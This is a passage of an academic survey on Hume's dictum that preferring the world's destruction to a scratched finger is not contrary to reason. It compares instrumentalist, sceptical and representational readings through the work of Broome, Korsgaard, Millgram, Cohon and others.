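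The numbers represent the order of the agent's preferences and the relative size of the gaps between them, not how good the outcomes are for the agent or anyone else. Doubling all three and adding 5 gives 25, 7 and 5, and the agent makes the same choices, with the same threshold of 90 per cent.

### A circular ranking

Another agent prefers no harm to the world's destruction, prefers the world's destruction to a scratch, and prefers a scratch to no harm. No set of numbers fits these preferences, because the number for a scratch would have to be both lower and higher than the number for no harm.

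This agent is odd because it will pay for a series of exchanges that leaves it where it began. If it holds a ticket that will bring about a scratch tomorrow, it will pay a penny to exchange it for one that will bring about the world's destruction, another penny to exchange that for one that will bring no harm, and a third to get the scratch ticket back. An agent that foresaw the whole sequence might refuse the first exchange, so the example is more an illustration than a proof.

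Hume's section gives no grounds for calling this agent unreasonable. The agent need not have any false beliefs, even about the three pence, and at each exchange it gets the thing it prefers by a method that works. Decision theory does give such grounds, because it requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers one thing to a second and the second to a third must prefer the first to the third. This requirement goes beyond Hume, who asks whether a passion comes with a false judgment, not whether preferences are consistent with one another.

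In Broome's terms, an extreme Humean believes that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. A moderate Humean believes that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. Most people who use decision theory in Hume's spirit are moderates, and Broome argues that their position is unstable.

### Broome's argument that consistency is empty

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who would choose staying at home over going to Rome, and Rome over mountaineering, but mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences seem circular.

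Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. So for him there are two ways of staying at home, and he ranks four outcomes:

1. staying at home, having turned down Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home, having turned down mountaineering

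The agent with the circular ranking can make its preferences transitive by dividing outcomes more finely. It can treat a scratch accepted instead of no harm as a different outcome from a scratch accepted instead of the world's destruction, and rank the first above no harm and the second below destruction. If people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, requiring transitivity rules out no pattern of choices.

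Broome considers two ways to stop this. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any division of outcomes, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Both approaches require judging which differences it is rational to care about. For example, it may be rational to care about looking like a coward but irrational to care about which alternative one turned down before being scratched. A Humean cannot make that judgment, because she believes that no preference is irrational in itself. Broome concludes that she must become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

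If the argument is sound, anyone who calls the circular agent irrational has to give up the idea behind Hume's finger sentence. There are at least two replies, and both appear in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*.

The first, which Dreier made in 1996, is to ask what Maurice cares about. If he minds turning down the mountains in particular, his pattern of choices is rational. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or had noticed and didn't care, it isn't. This limits the redescriptions without requiring a judgment about what is worth caring about. The article objects that Dreier's test looks for the special concern in the wrong place in some cases. A woman might make the same choices as Maurice because Rome makes her homesick whenever she knows she could have stayed at home, and then the trip to Rome is the option that needs dividing. Testing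 for every such concern would be laborious, as the article says, but that doesn't show that the facts about what she cares about are missing.

The article replies that decision theory starts only once someone has described the options, and assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Transitivity constrains preferences once the description is fixed, and changing the description changes the problem being assessed. Broome's question about which descriptions to allow therefore arises at an earlier stage, which decision theory does not address. This reply protects the theory but helps the moderate Humean less, since she still needs an answer to Broome's question. The article concedes that a more general argument against her might succeed at that earlier stage.

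Dreier's reply seems the better one, but it makes the irrationality of a circular ranking depend on facts about a person's mind that his choices don't reveal. Maurice, for example, can never choose between the two ways of staying at home.

The same difficulty affects the rule about means. Broome's version applies only to someone who doesn't care about the acts for their own sake. An agent that ignores the glove and presses the button has broken the rule unless it enjoys pressing buttons, and an observer can always suppose that it does. Hubin discusses a similar worry in *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, where he compares instrumentalism, as its critics see it, to the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who makes sure he is obeyed by ordering only what would have happened anyway. Hume's own test avoids the worry because whether someone has a false belief about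 causes doesn't depend on what else he might secretly want.

### The acknowledged lesser good

The examples of the finger and the stranger are easy to explain on the instrumentalist reading, since both involve unusual ends. Hume's third example, in which he prefers his own acknowledged lesser good to his greater, is harder to explain.

An instrumentalist can say that a person's good is one end among others. A man who stays up until three watching television knows that sleep would be better for him, but he wants the television more. In Hume's words, he has "a more ardent affection" for the lesser good. Decision theory then gives the television the higher number, because the numbers represent what he prefers, not what is good for him.

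This answer works for someone who doesn't much care about his own good. But most people do care, as Hume grants when he counts a general appetite for good among the calm passions. The man at the television may well have his own greater good as an end, know that going to bed would serve it, and still stay where he is. If so, he is like the gardener who holds the soapy water and doesn't spray, yet Hume says the man's preference is not contrary to reason. Some interpreters conclude that the instrumentalist reading fails and that Hume recognised no rational requirement even to take the means to one's ends.

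## The reading on which Hume denies practical reason altogether

A woman has a job interview, and the last bus that can get her there leaves at nine. She wants the job and knows she will lose her chance if she misses the bus, but she lets it leave without her for no particular reason. An instrumentalist would call her irrational. On the sceptical reading, Hume would not, because he thinks that she can use reason to learn about the bus but that reason sets no standards for action at all.

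Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, finds this reading among Hume's sympathisers as well as his critics, and says that John McDowell, Broome and Hubin, among others, hold some version of it. Its best-known defenders are Christine Korsgaard, Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram, who reach it by different arguments.

### Korsgaard, Hampton and Millgram

Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, came to this reading in two stages. In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), she distinguished doubt about whether formal principles of reason, such as Kant's rule that one should act only on principles that could hold for everyone, can tell anybody what to do from doubt about whether reason can move anybody to act. She took Hume's section on the will as the classic statement of the second doubt, but objected that he had no independent argument for it, because his conclusion that reason moves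 nobody depends on his assumption that reason deals only with relations of ideas and with causes.

At that stage Korsgaard still took Hume to accept reasoning from ends to means, but she complained that he had overlooked a kind of failure. Russell reports in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* that she called it "true irrationality". It occurs when a person has an end and sees an obvious and available way to reach it, but doesn't take it. By *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she had concluded that Hume could not count this as a failure of reason, and so that he had no theory of practical reason.

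Hampton's *Does Hume Have an Instrumental Conception of Practical Reason?* appeared in April 1995, in the same issue of Hume Studies as Millgram's paper. She argues from Hume's naturalism, his ambition to explain human beings by observation and causes alone. The rule that one should take the means to one's ends is supposed to bind people whatever they want, so its authority cannot come from any particular desire. Hampton thinks it is the same kind of authority that Kant claimed for moral commands, and that a naturalist who finds it mysterious in morality should find it mysterious here too. According to Mason, she concludes that Hume's naturalism leads him to give up the idea of practical reason. She thinks this view defies common sense.

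In *Was Hume a Humean?* (1995), Millgram points out that Hume presents the slave remark as the conclusion of an argument, so it should mean whatever the argument establishes. Hume says that all reasoning concerns either relations of ideas or matters of fact, and that neither kind produces an action by itself. These premises make no exception for reasoning about means, so the argument would be invalid if its conclusion were that means-end reasoning is the one legitimate kind of practical reasoning. The argument from original existence makes no exception either, since it puts every passion, including the desire to take a means, beyond reason's approval or criticism.

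The usual reply is that Hume says only that reason *alone* cannot move us, which leaves room for reason to work with desire. Millgram answers that an instrumentalist treats desires as premises, and nearly all reasoning needs premises. If using premises meant that reason wasn't acting alone, Hume would have said nothing special about action. On Millgram's account, "alone" means that after reasoning has finished and produced a belief, a passion must still be present, and what happens between the two is not reasoning. Hume's account of the passions supports this, since it is hard to see how a passion, which represents nothing, could serve as a premise.

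### Why Hume might have believed it

Millgram admits the premises beg the question. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning will want to know why it isn't a third kind beside the two on Hume's list. Millgram thinks Hume found the list natural because of Hume's theory of how thoughts get their content.

For Hume, an idea is something like a mental picture of whatever it resembles and was copied from. He therefore has to explain how believing in a golden mountain differs from merely imagining one. He can't add anything to the picture, because that would change what it is a picture of. In Millgram's example, writing the word "belief" across the top of a landscape only produces a landscape with skywriting in it. Hume can vary only the picture's brightness, which he calls vivacity, so he makes a belief a brighter idea than one we merely imagine.

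Desire has no place on this scale. If desire were brighter than belief, enough evidence for a golden mountain could turn belief in it into desire for it. If desire came between fancy and belief, a fading belief would become a desire before it became a fancy. Millgram concludes that Hume had to deny that desires are pictures. Reasoning works on content, and desires have none, so they can be neither premises nor conclusions of reasoning.

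If this is right, a modern instrumentalist can't just make a few repairs to Hume's arguments and borrow them, because they depend on a theory of mental pictures that few philosophers now accept. It would also help explain why the arguments are missing from the second *Enquiry*. In the Appendix to the *Treatise*, Hume admits he was wrong to say that two ideas of the same object can differ only in vivacity. Millgram calls this strong circumstantial evidence, which seems a little generous, because Hume had other motives for shortening his later books.

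Smith, who also reads Hume as a sceptic, explains the scepticism differently. On Smith's account, Hume thought that moving from some beliefs to another in deduction is rational because the move mirrors a valid step from premises to a conclusion. But wanting a toothache to stop and believing that a dentist can stop it do not entail wanting to see the dentist, in the way that two statements can entail a third. Smith thinks Hume was a sceptic about learning from experience for the same reason. Yet Hume kept using causal reasoning and drew up rules for doing it well. Someone who accepts Smith's explanation might therefore ask whether Hume could have done the same for reasoning about what to do, though he wrote no such rules for it.

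### The toothache

The woman with a bad tooth wants the pain to stop. She knows that only a dentist can stop it, that one is free at two o'clock, and that she can afford the bill. She isn't afraid of the drill and has nothing else to do. At two o'clock she is at home on the sofa with her tooth still hurting.

The woman makes neither of the mistakes that Hume thinks can make a passion unreasonable. Her toothache and the dentist both exist, and she is right about what would cure her. She hasn't chosen a bad means, because she hasn't chosen any. Taken literally, Hume's words imply that nothing here is contrary to reason.

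Now suppose she holds a cold spoon against her cheek, knowing that it does nothing for her. She has chosen an insufficient means without deceiving herself. Hume twice states his clause on means without mentioning false judgment, and that wording seems to apply to her. But between those two statements he writes that a passion "must be accompany'd with some false judgment, in order to its being unreasonable", so it is hard to believe that he meant the shorter wording to introduce a fault that involves no false judgment.

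In *Against All Reason?* (written 2000–2003), Stephen Finlay says he knows of no place where Hume explicitly denies that failing to take the means to one's ends is contrary to reason. But he thinks the denial clearly follows from the passage in Book 3 where Hume says that passions, volitions and actions can be neither true nor false. Staying on the sofa is an action, so it can't be contrary to reason, and going to the dentist can't conform to reason either.

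Hume would still find the woman strange, because he thinks people's aversion to a pain normally makes them want the remedy. Millgram adds that creatures built this way are likely to do better than others, though Hume had no theory of evolution. But the fact that a process usually happens doesn't make it a rule people ought to follow. In Millgram's version of the case, a man wants a persimmon, works out that there is one on top of the refrigerator, and feels no inclination to fetch it. Hume, as Millgram reads him, would say the man has made no mistake.

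Hume never gives a case quite like these. Hampton thinks he comes close when he says it is not contrary to reason to prefer my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater. According to Finlay, she takes the "greater good" to be the means to the end a person prefers more, so that Hume is describing someone who knowingly passes up the means to what he most wants. Finlay objects that this makes Hume contradict himself, since Hume also holds that people's desires follow their beliefs about means. Hume's wording also counts against Hampton's reading, because the person in his example has "a more ardent affection" for the lesser good, and so wants it more. He may be imprudent, but he hasn't necessarily failed to pursue his strongest desire. The example therefore supports the sceptical reading less directly than Hampton suggests, although it does show that Hume put prudence outside reason's authority.

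### A rule nobody could break

Many people's first response to the woman on the sofa is that she can't really want the pain to stop. Korsgaard's 1997 argument begins from a similar thought. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, quotes her claim that Hume identifies a person's end with what he wants most, and that the test of what he wants most "appears to be what he actually does". The argument can be set out in four steps:

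1. A rule can guide a person only if it is possible for that person to break it.
2. For Hume, a person's end is whatever he wants most, and his actions show what that is.
3. So whatever a person does, he is pursuing his end.
4. So nobody can break the rule "take the means to your ends", and it guides nobody.

If the woman goes to the dentist, her end was relief, and if she stays on the sofa, it was comfort. Either way, she took the means to her end. A road sign that required drivers to travel at whatever speed they were already going would have the same defect. No driver could disobey it, so it couldn't require anyone to slow down.

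Hume's remark about corrected beliefs seems to remove the possibility of breaking the rule in another way. He writes that "the moment we perceive" that a means is insufficient, our passions yield to reason "without any opposition". If that always happened, nobody could go on wanting something as a means after learning that it was useless. If desire always spread from an end to the known means, nobody could fail to want a means they knew would work. If both were true, people would conform to the rule automatically. Korsgaard uses her argument to explain why Hume never describes a person who makes no mistake and still declines to take the means to an end they acknowledge.

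Step 2 is the weak point. Hume never says that a person's actions settle what his ends are, and some of what he says suggests otherwise. He says that people often resist a violent passion "in prosecution of their interests and designs", and that even people with great strength of mind sometimes give in. Someone who gives in presumably still has the design. Passions also don't always yield as promptly as Hume claims in this section. Millgram points to a passage later in Book 2 that suggests a person already on his way to get something may well carry on after learning that the trip is pointless.

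Sinhababu uses a similar distinction to defend modern Humeans against Korsgaard. He separates how strong a desire is as a standing disposition from how hard it pushes at a given moment. A vivid sight or thought can make a weaker desire push harder than a stronger one, and someone who then acts on the weaker desire acts irrationally by the standard of his own desires. The woman's wish to be rid of her toothache might be much stronger than her wish to stay on the sofa, but the sofa's softness might be more vivid at two o'clock. It is therefore possible to break the rule. Hume makes a similar comparison with a one-pound weight that lifts a hundred because of where it hangs, but he uses it to show that such a preference is nothing extraordinary, and he never says that reason condemns it.

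Korsgaard also argues that Hume has no room for rational guidance, because he thinks that all necessity is causal. As Mason reconstructs the argument, Hume calls an action necessary when an observer who knew the person's character and circumstances would expect it. The woman's sister may be certain that the woman will go to the dentist, but that is different from the woman seeing that she has to go.

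Korsgaard also uses Hume's is-ought passage to argue against the instrumentalist. In that passage, from Book 3, Hume complains that writers move without explanation from what is the case to what ought to be. He doesn't think that wanting something is itself a reason to pursue it. So for him, the rule about means could only be that if you are in fact going to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means. That would derive a reason from a mere fact, which is the step he complains about. Korsgaard concludes that nobody can be required to take the means to an end unless some other principle determines which ends people should adopt.

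This is a serious problem for modern instrumentalists, but it is weaker as evidence about Hume. It shows that accepting the rule about means would have made him inconsistent, which does not rule out that he accepted it. The case for the sceptical reading depends more on what Hume wrote about false judgments than on what he could consistently have added.

Finlay agrees with Korsgaard that a rule must be breakable, but he concludes that Hume was right and that the rule about means doesn't exist. He adds that a command of reason must be one that any reasoning person can see is fair, and he argues that no version of the rule passes both tests. If a man has set his heart on giving his wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it, reason surely doesn't command the theft, so the rule has to allow him to give up the end instead. Merely wanting something can't trigger the rule either.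 If someone longs for world peace but believes that the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population, it would be absurd to demand that he either start killing or stop valuing peace.

So the rule has to apply to ends that people "will", and Finlay finds "willing" hard to define. If willing relief only means wanting it, the rule is too demanding. If it means actually pursuing relief, the woman on the sofa doesn't will it, and so hasn't broken the rule. An instrumentalist needs something in between, perhaps a settled intention. Suppose she had written the appointment in her diary and still intended to keep it as two o'clock passed. Most people would feel that something had gone wrong with her thinking, and the sceptical view is hardest to accept in cases like this.

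### Replies on Hume's behalf

Radcliffe (1997), in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, argues that Hume does have an instrumentalist theory, because instrumentalism doesn't have to include a command of reason. Mason sets out her main example. A woman has had a success and is about to see a friend whom the news would hurt. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Cruelty is vicious, so I ought to avoid it.
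2. Keeping quiet about my success is necessary if I am to avoid being cruel to my friend.
3. So I ought to keep quiet about it.

The first belief comes from the displeasure Hume thinks we feel at cruelty when we consider it impartially. The second comes from ordinary causal reasoning. Together they support a conclusion that can lead to action. Radcliffe thinks this should be called practical reasoning, and that insisting on a command it would be irrational to disobey assumes Kant's view from the start.

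Someone who reaches the third line and boasts anyway is "less than a morally virtuous person", in Radcliffe's phrase, but she hasn't violated a requirement of reason. The same goes for the woman with the toothache. She can reason that she ought to look after her health, that only the dentist can help, and that she therefore ought to go. If she stays on the sofa, she is imprudent, and Hume counts prudence among the virtues, but she has made no error in reasoning. Radcliffe and the sceptics therefore agree about the case, but they still dispute whether reasoning that leads towards action, without rationally requiring it, should count as practical reasoning. Millgram thinks this use of "practical" is too loose, since any belief can influence what somebody does, and all reasoning would then be practical.

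Kieran Setiya's *Hume on Practical Reason* (2004) is another standard text in this dispute. Persu, in *Instrumental Rationality and Skepticism*, examines it alongside Hampton's paper to decide whether "sceptic" is the right word for Hume. Mason thinks the answer depends on what practical reason is. If it is only the ability to reflect on how to act and to be guided by the result, Hume plainly thinks that people have it and that some exercise it better than others. His standard for exercising it well is the character that people approve of from an impartial point of view. That seems right, and it corrects the impression that a sceptical Hume has nothing to say to the woman on the sofa. But it doesn't give him a standard of *reason*, and the finger sentence is about what is contrary to reason.

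*Humean Rationality: More Than Purely Instrumental?* (2025), an article in an economic history journal, argues that Hume's theory of practical rationality is more complex than the instrumental one and contains normative elements. Whether this counts against the sceptical reading depends on where the norms come from, since sceptics can accept norms that rest on moral feeling or on the usefulness of a rule.

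### "Is, and ought only to be"

If Hume thinks reason sets no standards for action, it is odd that he uses "ought" when he calls reason the slave of the passions. An instrumentalist can read this "ought" as a norm that reason should serve the passions by finding out how to satisfy them.

Even so, it would be a norm for reason and would not tell the passions to accept what reason finds. In the toothache case, reason has served the woman well by informing her about the dentist, but her desires haven't responded. An instrumentalist needs a rule that they should. Millgram argues that the image of the slave counts against instrumentalism, because slaves don't give their masters orders. On the instrumentalist's picture, reason comes back with new desires that the passions must adopt or be irrational.

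It is also hard to read the "ought" as a command addressed to reason. Hume has just argued that reason *cannot* oppose the passions, so the command would forbid something he thinks impossible, and it would fail Korsgaard's test as the rule about means does. He also gives no separate argument for it. His arguments concern what reason can do, so if the "ought" is a new norm, he has moved from an "is" to an "ought" without explaining how.

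Hume is more likely to be addressing philosophers. He opens the section by reporting their view that a rational creature whose passions challenge reason "ought to oppose" them until they submit. Three paragraphs later he reverses this view. On this reading, he means that moralists should stop telling people to let reason rule, because it isn't equipped to. This is a recommendation, which suggests that Hume is doing more than describing the mind. A sceptic can accept it, because it is advice about what to expect of reason and doesn't require the passions to obey reason's findings.

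### The lines each side has to explain away

The hardest line for the instrumentalist to explain comes at the end of the paragraph containing the finger sentence, where Hume says that even when a false judgment accompanies a passion, the unreasonable thing is the judgment and "not the passion, properly speaking". In Book 3 he extends the point to actions. An instrumentalist can say that Hume is speaking strictly here and that his real view is the looser one, on which a passion can be unreasonable. Nicholas Sturgeon, in an unpublished paper that Millgram quotes, says that the strict account is "not worth taking seriously" and doubts that Hume took it seriously himself. Millgram answers that if we always interpret philosophers as agreeing with what we find plausible, we will never learn anything surprising from them. Millgram's position is stronger, since Hume repeats the strict account and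 bases an argument against the moral rationalists on it. The looser view doesn't help the instrumentalist much either, because it still counts a passion as unreasonable only when a false judgment accompanies it.

The sceptic also has several passages to explain. One is the shorter wording about insufficient means, and another is Hume's statement that the passions "yield to our reason". "Yield" suggests obedience, but Hume's example is a man who stops longing for a fruit when he learns that it tastes bad, and that change requires no rule. Radcliffe also cites a passage from Book 1 where Hume says that people, "in adapting means to ends, are guided by reason and design". This is better evidence for her, since he is describing purposeful action. But he is arguing there that animals think, and he means that people don't pursue pleasure and avoid pain by accident. He doesn't say that a person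 who fails to adapt means to ends offends against reason.

The most awkward passage for the sceptical reading is outside the *Treatise*, in the first Appendix to the second *Enquiry*. Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. Hume concludes that one thing can't *always* be a reason why another is desired, which seems to imply that it sometimes is. By "reason" he might mean only an explanation. Millgram more naturally allows that Hume may by then have come to accept reasoning about means.

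These texts favour the sceptical reading of the *Treatise*, though Hume never considers the dentist case and may not have noticed what his words imply about it. The sceptical reading makes the finger sentence more radical than the instrumentalist reading does. The man who prefers the world's destruction to a scratch could know that pressing a button would save his finger, have no desire that weighed against pressing it, and still not press it. Hume would have no more grounds for calling the man's inaction contrary to reason than for calling the preference itself so.

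## The reading on which passions cannot be true or false

Instrumentalists and sceptics disagree about what Hume thinks reason can require of a person who has to act. Other interpreters read him more narrowly. They take "contrary to reason" to mean something close to "false", and a preference can't be false because it doesn't represent anything. On this reading, preferring the world's destruction to a scratched finger is horrible, but it isn't in itself a mistake.

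The best support for this reading is in the opening section of Book 3, where Hume repeats that reason discovers only truth and falsehood, and that passions, volitions and actions can't be true or false because they don't refer to anything else. It follows that neither preferring the scratch nor preferring the world's destruction can conform to reason or be contrary to it.

If a passion is like a man's height, as Hume says, it cannot be contrary to reason. Being forty feet tall is not contrary to reason either, but that is no evidence that anyone is that tall and no reason to want to be. Likewise, on the narrow reading, we cannot infer from Hume's sentence about the finger whether anyone sane or clever would have the preference, or whether it would be all right to have it.

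Sceptics also accept this argument, and they are right that it leaves reason with no rule about taking the means to one's ends. They conclude that Hume has no theory of practical reason. Someone who reads his claim narrowly need not accept that conclusion, because "reason" here is only the faculty that discovers truths. People may have other standards for judging preferences, and Hume plainly thinks they have moral ones.

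### Blameable but not unreasonable

Hume's opponents in Book 3 hold that virtue is nothing but conformity to reason. He thinks his argument has a "double advantage" against them because it proves his case both directly and indirectly.

Hume's direct proof is that actions can be laudable or blameable but can't be reasonable or unreasonable, so being blameable is not the same as being unreasonable. In the same way, numbers can be odd but can't be heavy, so being odd is not the same as being heavy. One online text, *From Hume's Treatise of Human Nature, Book III, Part I*, omits "or unreasonable" and has only that actions "cannot be reasonable". This doesn't leave room for unreasonable actions, because Hume has already ruled them out in the previous paragraph.

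In his indirect proof, Hume argues that reason can make someone drop an opinion by contradicting it, but can't immediately prevent or produce an action this way, because an action contains nothing to contradict. Morality does prevent and produce actions, so he concludes that moral distinctions can't come from reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he relies, without defending it, on the doubtful principle that if one thing alone can't produce an effect, it can't produce anything else that does. A factory can't immediately cure a headache, for example, but it can make pills that do. The narrow reading needs only the direct proof, which doesn't rely on this principle.

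Hume is also stricter in Book 3 than in Book 2 about calling a passion unreasonable because it rests on a mistake. In Book 2 he allows this, though he adds that "properly speaking" only the judgment is unreasonable. In Book 3 he calls it an "abusive way of speaking, which philosophy will scarce allow of", and later a "figurative and improper" one. These remarks strongly support the narrow reading.

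He then argues that if wickedness were a kind of falsehood, all vices would be equal. A belief is either false or it isn't, so it would make no difference "whether the question be concerning an apple or a kingdom". Hume doesn't apply this argument to the scratched finger, but it applies there too. Someone who thinks the man's fault is an error has to explain why it is so much worse than being wrong about the price of apples. The obvious explanation is that more is at stake, but Hume would answer that higher stakes don't make a judgment more false.

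The narrow reading fits Book 3 better than it fits the paragraph about the scratched finger. In that paragraph, Hume chose an example that involves no false judgment. If he had meant only that preferences can't be false, a preference based on an obvious mistake would have worked just as well. A narrow reader should therefore also accept the looser point that someone could prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger without getting any fact wrong.

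### Cohon, Owen and Garrett on what represents

Cohon and Owen (1997), in *Hume on representation, reason and motivation*, set out to explain why Hume says that passions represent nothing. They call the passage the Representation Argument, the name most scholars now use, and read it alongside Book 1. On their account, Hume thinks that only ideas represent. Impressions do not, whether they are the pain of a sunburn, a patch of red that someone is looking at, or a fit of anger. His claim about passions is then one case of a general rule. Ise reads Hume similarly, and describes the thoughts that go with some passions as merely "attending circumstances".

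Don Garrett, another leading interpreter, denies the general rule and argues that for Hume at least some impressions represent, according to Cottrell (2021) in *Representation and Copying in Hume’s Treatise and Later Works*. Hume gives some evidence for this when he mentions a "compound impression, which represents extension". If Garrett is right, Hume can't infer that anger represents nothing merely because anger is an impression. Garrett still agrees with Cohon and Owen that Hume held the premise that passions don't represent, but they differ over why it is true.

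Cohon and Owen also say that their interpretation holds "no comfort" for noncognitivists, who think that moral judgments express feelings and can't be true or false. The narrow reading can look like an early version of that view, because if the man's preference can't be true or false, perhaps our disapproval of it can't be either.

Cohon separates the feeling of disapproval from the belief that someone is vicious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she takes the belief to be an idea copied from the feeling, so it can represent something. Radcliffe, commenting on Cohon's book *Hume's Morality* in *Reason, Morality, and Hume's "Active Principles"* (2008), reads Cohon's Hume as holding that moral qualities depend on minds but that there is still moral knowledge. If this is right, the man's preference is neither true nor false, but "that preference is vicious" is true, and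 we can know it.

### How anger can be anger at someone

The main objection to the premise is that people are nearly always angry *at* somebody. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality. Hume seems to deny it, saying that when he is angry he has no more "reference to any other object" than when he is thirsty, sick or over five feet tall. Cottrell notes that even thirst is an odd example, because a thirsty person wants something to drink.

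Hume also spends much of Book 2 describing the objects of the passions. The object of pride and humility is oneself, and the object of love and hatred is some other person. When a man fears for a sick friend, the object of his fear is his friend's life or death. Annette Baier, in *A Progress of Sentiments* (1991), therefore complained that "one very silly paragraph" contradicts Hume's general account. Qu's *The Simple Duality* quotes Baier's phrase, along with Terence Penelhum, who called the passage a "wildly implausible denial", and Robert Fogelin, who called it a "disaster".

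The usual reply is that the object belongs to an idea connected with the passion. Suppose I am afraid for a friend who is having an operation. My idea of her dying causes an unpleasant feeling. The idea represents her death, and the fear is about her death because that idea causes it, but the feeling itself doesn't represent anything.

With pride, the idea of the object comes after the feeling. A man's beautiful house pleases him, and because the house is his, that pleasure produces the further pleasure of pride. He is the object of his pride because the feeling turns his thoughts to himself. Garrett, Cohon and Owen defend versions of this reply, and Cottrell accepts it as an answer to Baier. On this account, pride can consistently have an object and represent nothing.

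Some philosophers think the tie between a passion and its object must be closer than cause and effect. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Adrian Piper argues that nobody can feel what Hume calls desire without at the same time thinking of the thing desired. Hume could agree, as long as the thought and the desire are two separate things that always occur together.

Qu agrees that pride and the idea of oneself are two things, and that the first causes the second, but denies that this causal link is what makes pride about oneself. Hume says it is "absolutely impossible" for pride to look beyond the self, and in the *Dissertation on the Passions* he calls this direction "essential" to it. He also calls it an original quality, meaning one he can't explain further, and a quality he finds *in* the passion. If pride were about oneself only because it tends to bring the idea of oneself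 to mind, Hume could have explained its direction by his ordinary principles of association, and we could conceive of a pride that brought something else to mind.

Garrett answered, in correspondence with Qu, that the causal link is so entrenched that it merely seems necessary. Qu replies that the sun's rising every morning is just as entrenched, yet we can easily imagine it not rising tomorrow. Cohon suspects that critics who treat the link as logical are reading a twentieth-century view back into Hume.

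Qu's own solution is that passions are intrinsically directed at things but don't represent them. To represent something, in Hume's sense, is to resemble it and derive from it, as a copy does. My anger is directed at the man who insulted me, but it neither resembles him nor copies him. This raises a puzzle, because Hume calls passions simple, and a passion with both a feel and a direction seems to have two parts. Qu answers by comparing such a passion to a white globe. We can think about the globe's colour and shape separately by comparing it with other white things and other round things, but they are not separable parts of it.

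The usual reply fits the disputed paragraph better, because it implies that the feeling of anger, taken by itself, refers to nothing, as Hume says. Qu has to treat that remark as awkward and misleading, but Qu's account fits Hume's pages on pride better. The narrow reading can use either account, because on both a passion isn't a copy, and only a copy can fail to match its original.

### Grief that copies grief

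Cottrell's more serious worry is that some passions do seem to be copies. It comes from Hume's account of sympathy, the process by which one person comes to share another's feelings.

Suppose I see a friend crying because her father has died. I form an idea of her grief, which on Hume's principles I must have copied from some earlier grief of my own. My lively awareness of myself then makes this idea livelier, until it "acquires such a degree of force" that I actually grieve. Hume sometimes writes as if the idea turns into the grief, and sometimes as if the grief follows it. Cottrell argues that my grief is a copy either way. If the idea turns into the grief, it was already a copy, and it remains one when it becomes livelier. If the grief follows the idea, the idea causes the grief and the grief closely resembles it, which is all Hume seems to mean by copying.

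Someone might object that sympathetic grief isn't a copy, because it gains liveliness and copies normally lose it. Cottrell doesn't see why that difference should matter. Beliefs about the future also gain liveliness from another perception, and Hume still counts them as copies.

Cottrell concludes that Hume can't consistently hold, in the *Treatise*, both that every copy represents and that no passion does. This weakens the narrow reading without refuting it, because Hume can keep his claim about passions if he gives up the claim that every copy represents. But scholars also credited him with the view that only copies represent, and they used it to explain why he thought passions don't. That explanation fails for any passion that is itself a copy, so we still have his statement that passions represent nothing but a weaker account of why he believed it.

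The problem bears on the scratched finger because, for Hume, strangers' feelings affect us through sympathy. Most people's concern about the end of the world is therefore largely of the kind that looks like a copy of other people's feelings, and perhaps a copy can be unfaithful. If my friend was in fact crying with relief, my grief doesn't match what she feels. Hume could say that the mistake lies in my judgment that she was grieving. But even if the grief itself were unfaithful, the man with the finger wouldn't be making that mistake, because he hasn't copied other people's feelings at all.

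### The finger sentence without the premise

Hume left the Representation Argument out of his later books, so Cottrell thinks he abandoned it. It therefore matters whether the finger sentence would still be true if passions did represent things. That depends on how they represent them.

A passion may include an idea of its object. Amyas Merivale, whom Cottrell cites, thinks that Hume adopted this view of pride, love and similar passions in the *Dissertation*. If I hate my neighbour because I picture him poisoning my dog, and he never touched the dog, then part of my hatred might be false. Hume would then have to withdraw his remark that only the judgment is unreasonable, never the passion. His claim about the scratched finger would still hold, because the man's ideas of the scratch and of everyone's death could be accurate even if they were part of his preference.

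Desires might instead represent states of affairs without claiming that they obtain. If I want it to rain and the sky stays clear, my wish doesn't match the weather, but I haven't made a mistake about it. This is the difference in direction of fit that Smith uses in his argument about motivation. Some interpreters already read Hume this way. Qu reports that Cass Weller takes the passage to deny only that passions assert anything, and that James Baillie takes Hume to deny only that they can be true or false. This reading is enough to explain the finger sentence, because a man who wants the world to end rather than suffer a scratch asserts nothing by wanting it.

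Hume's claim about the scratched finger is seriously threatened only if passions represent things as good or bad. Fear might represent a dog as dangerous, and a preference might represent one outcome as better than another. The preference for the world's destruction over a scratch would then represent the destruction as better. If the destruction is in fact worse, the preference is false and therefore contrary to reason, even by Hume's own definition.

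Hume can reply with his example of the acknowledged lesser good. A man who stays up watching television prefers it to sleep while knowing that sleep would be better for him. If preferring something meant representing it as better, he would be representing television as both better and worse than sleep. Hume finds nothing strange in such a man, so he presumably thinks that preferring something and judging it better are different states. The reply isn't conclusive, because a preference might persist against what a person knows, just as a stick in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight.

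Hume would then have to deny that reason could discover such a fact about better and worse. He has arguments for this in Book 3 that don't depend on whether passions represent. In one, a sapling grows up and destroys its parent oak. Hume says the sapling stands in the same relations to its parent as a child who murders his father, yet nobody thinks the sapling wicked, so wickedness can't consist in relations that reason detects. A rationalist would answer that the child knows what he is doing and the sapling doesn't. Hume replies that the child's will is only a different cause of the same relations. Few of his opponents would grant that.

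## What Hume, Adam Smith and Thomas Reid said against such a preference

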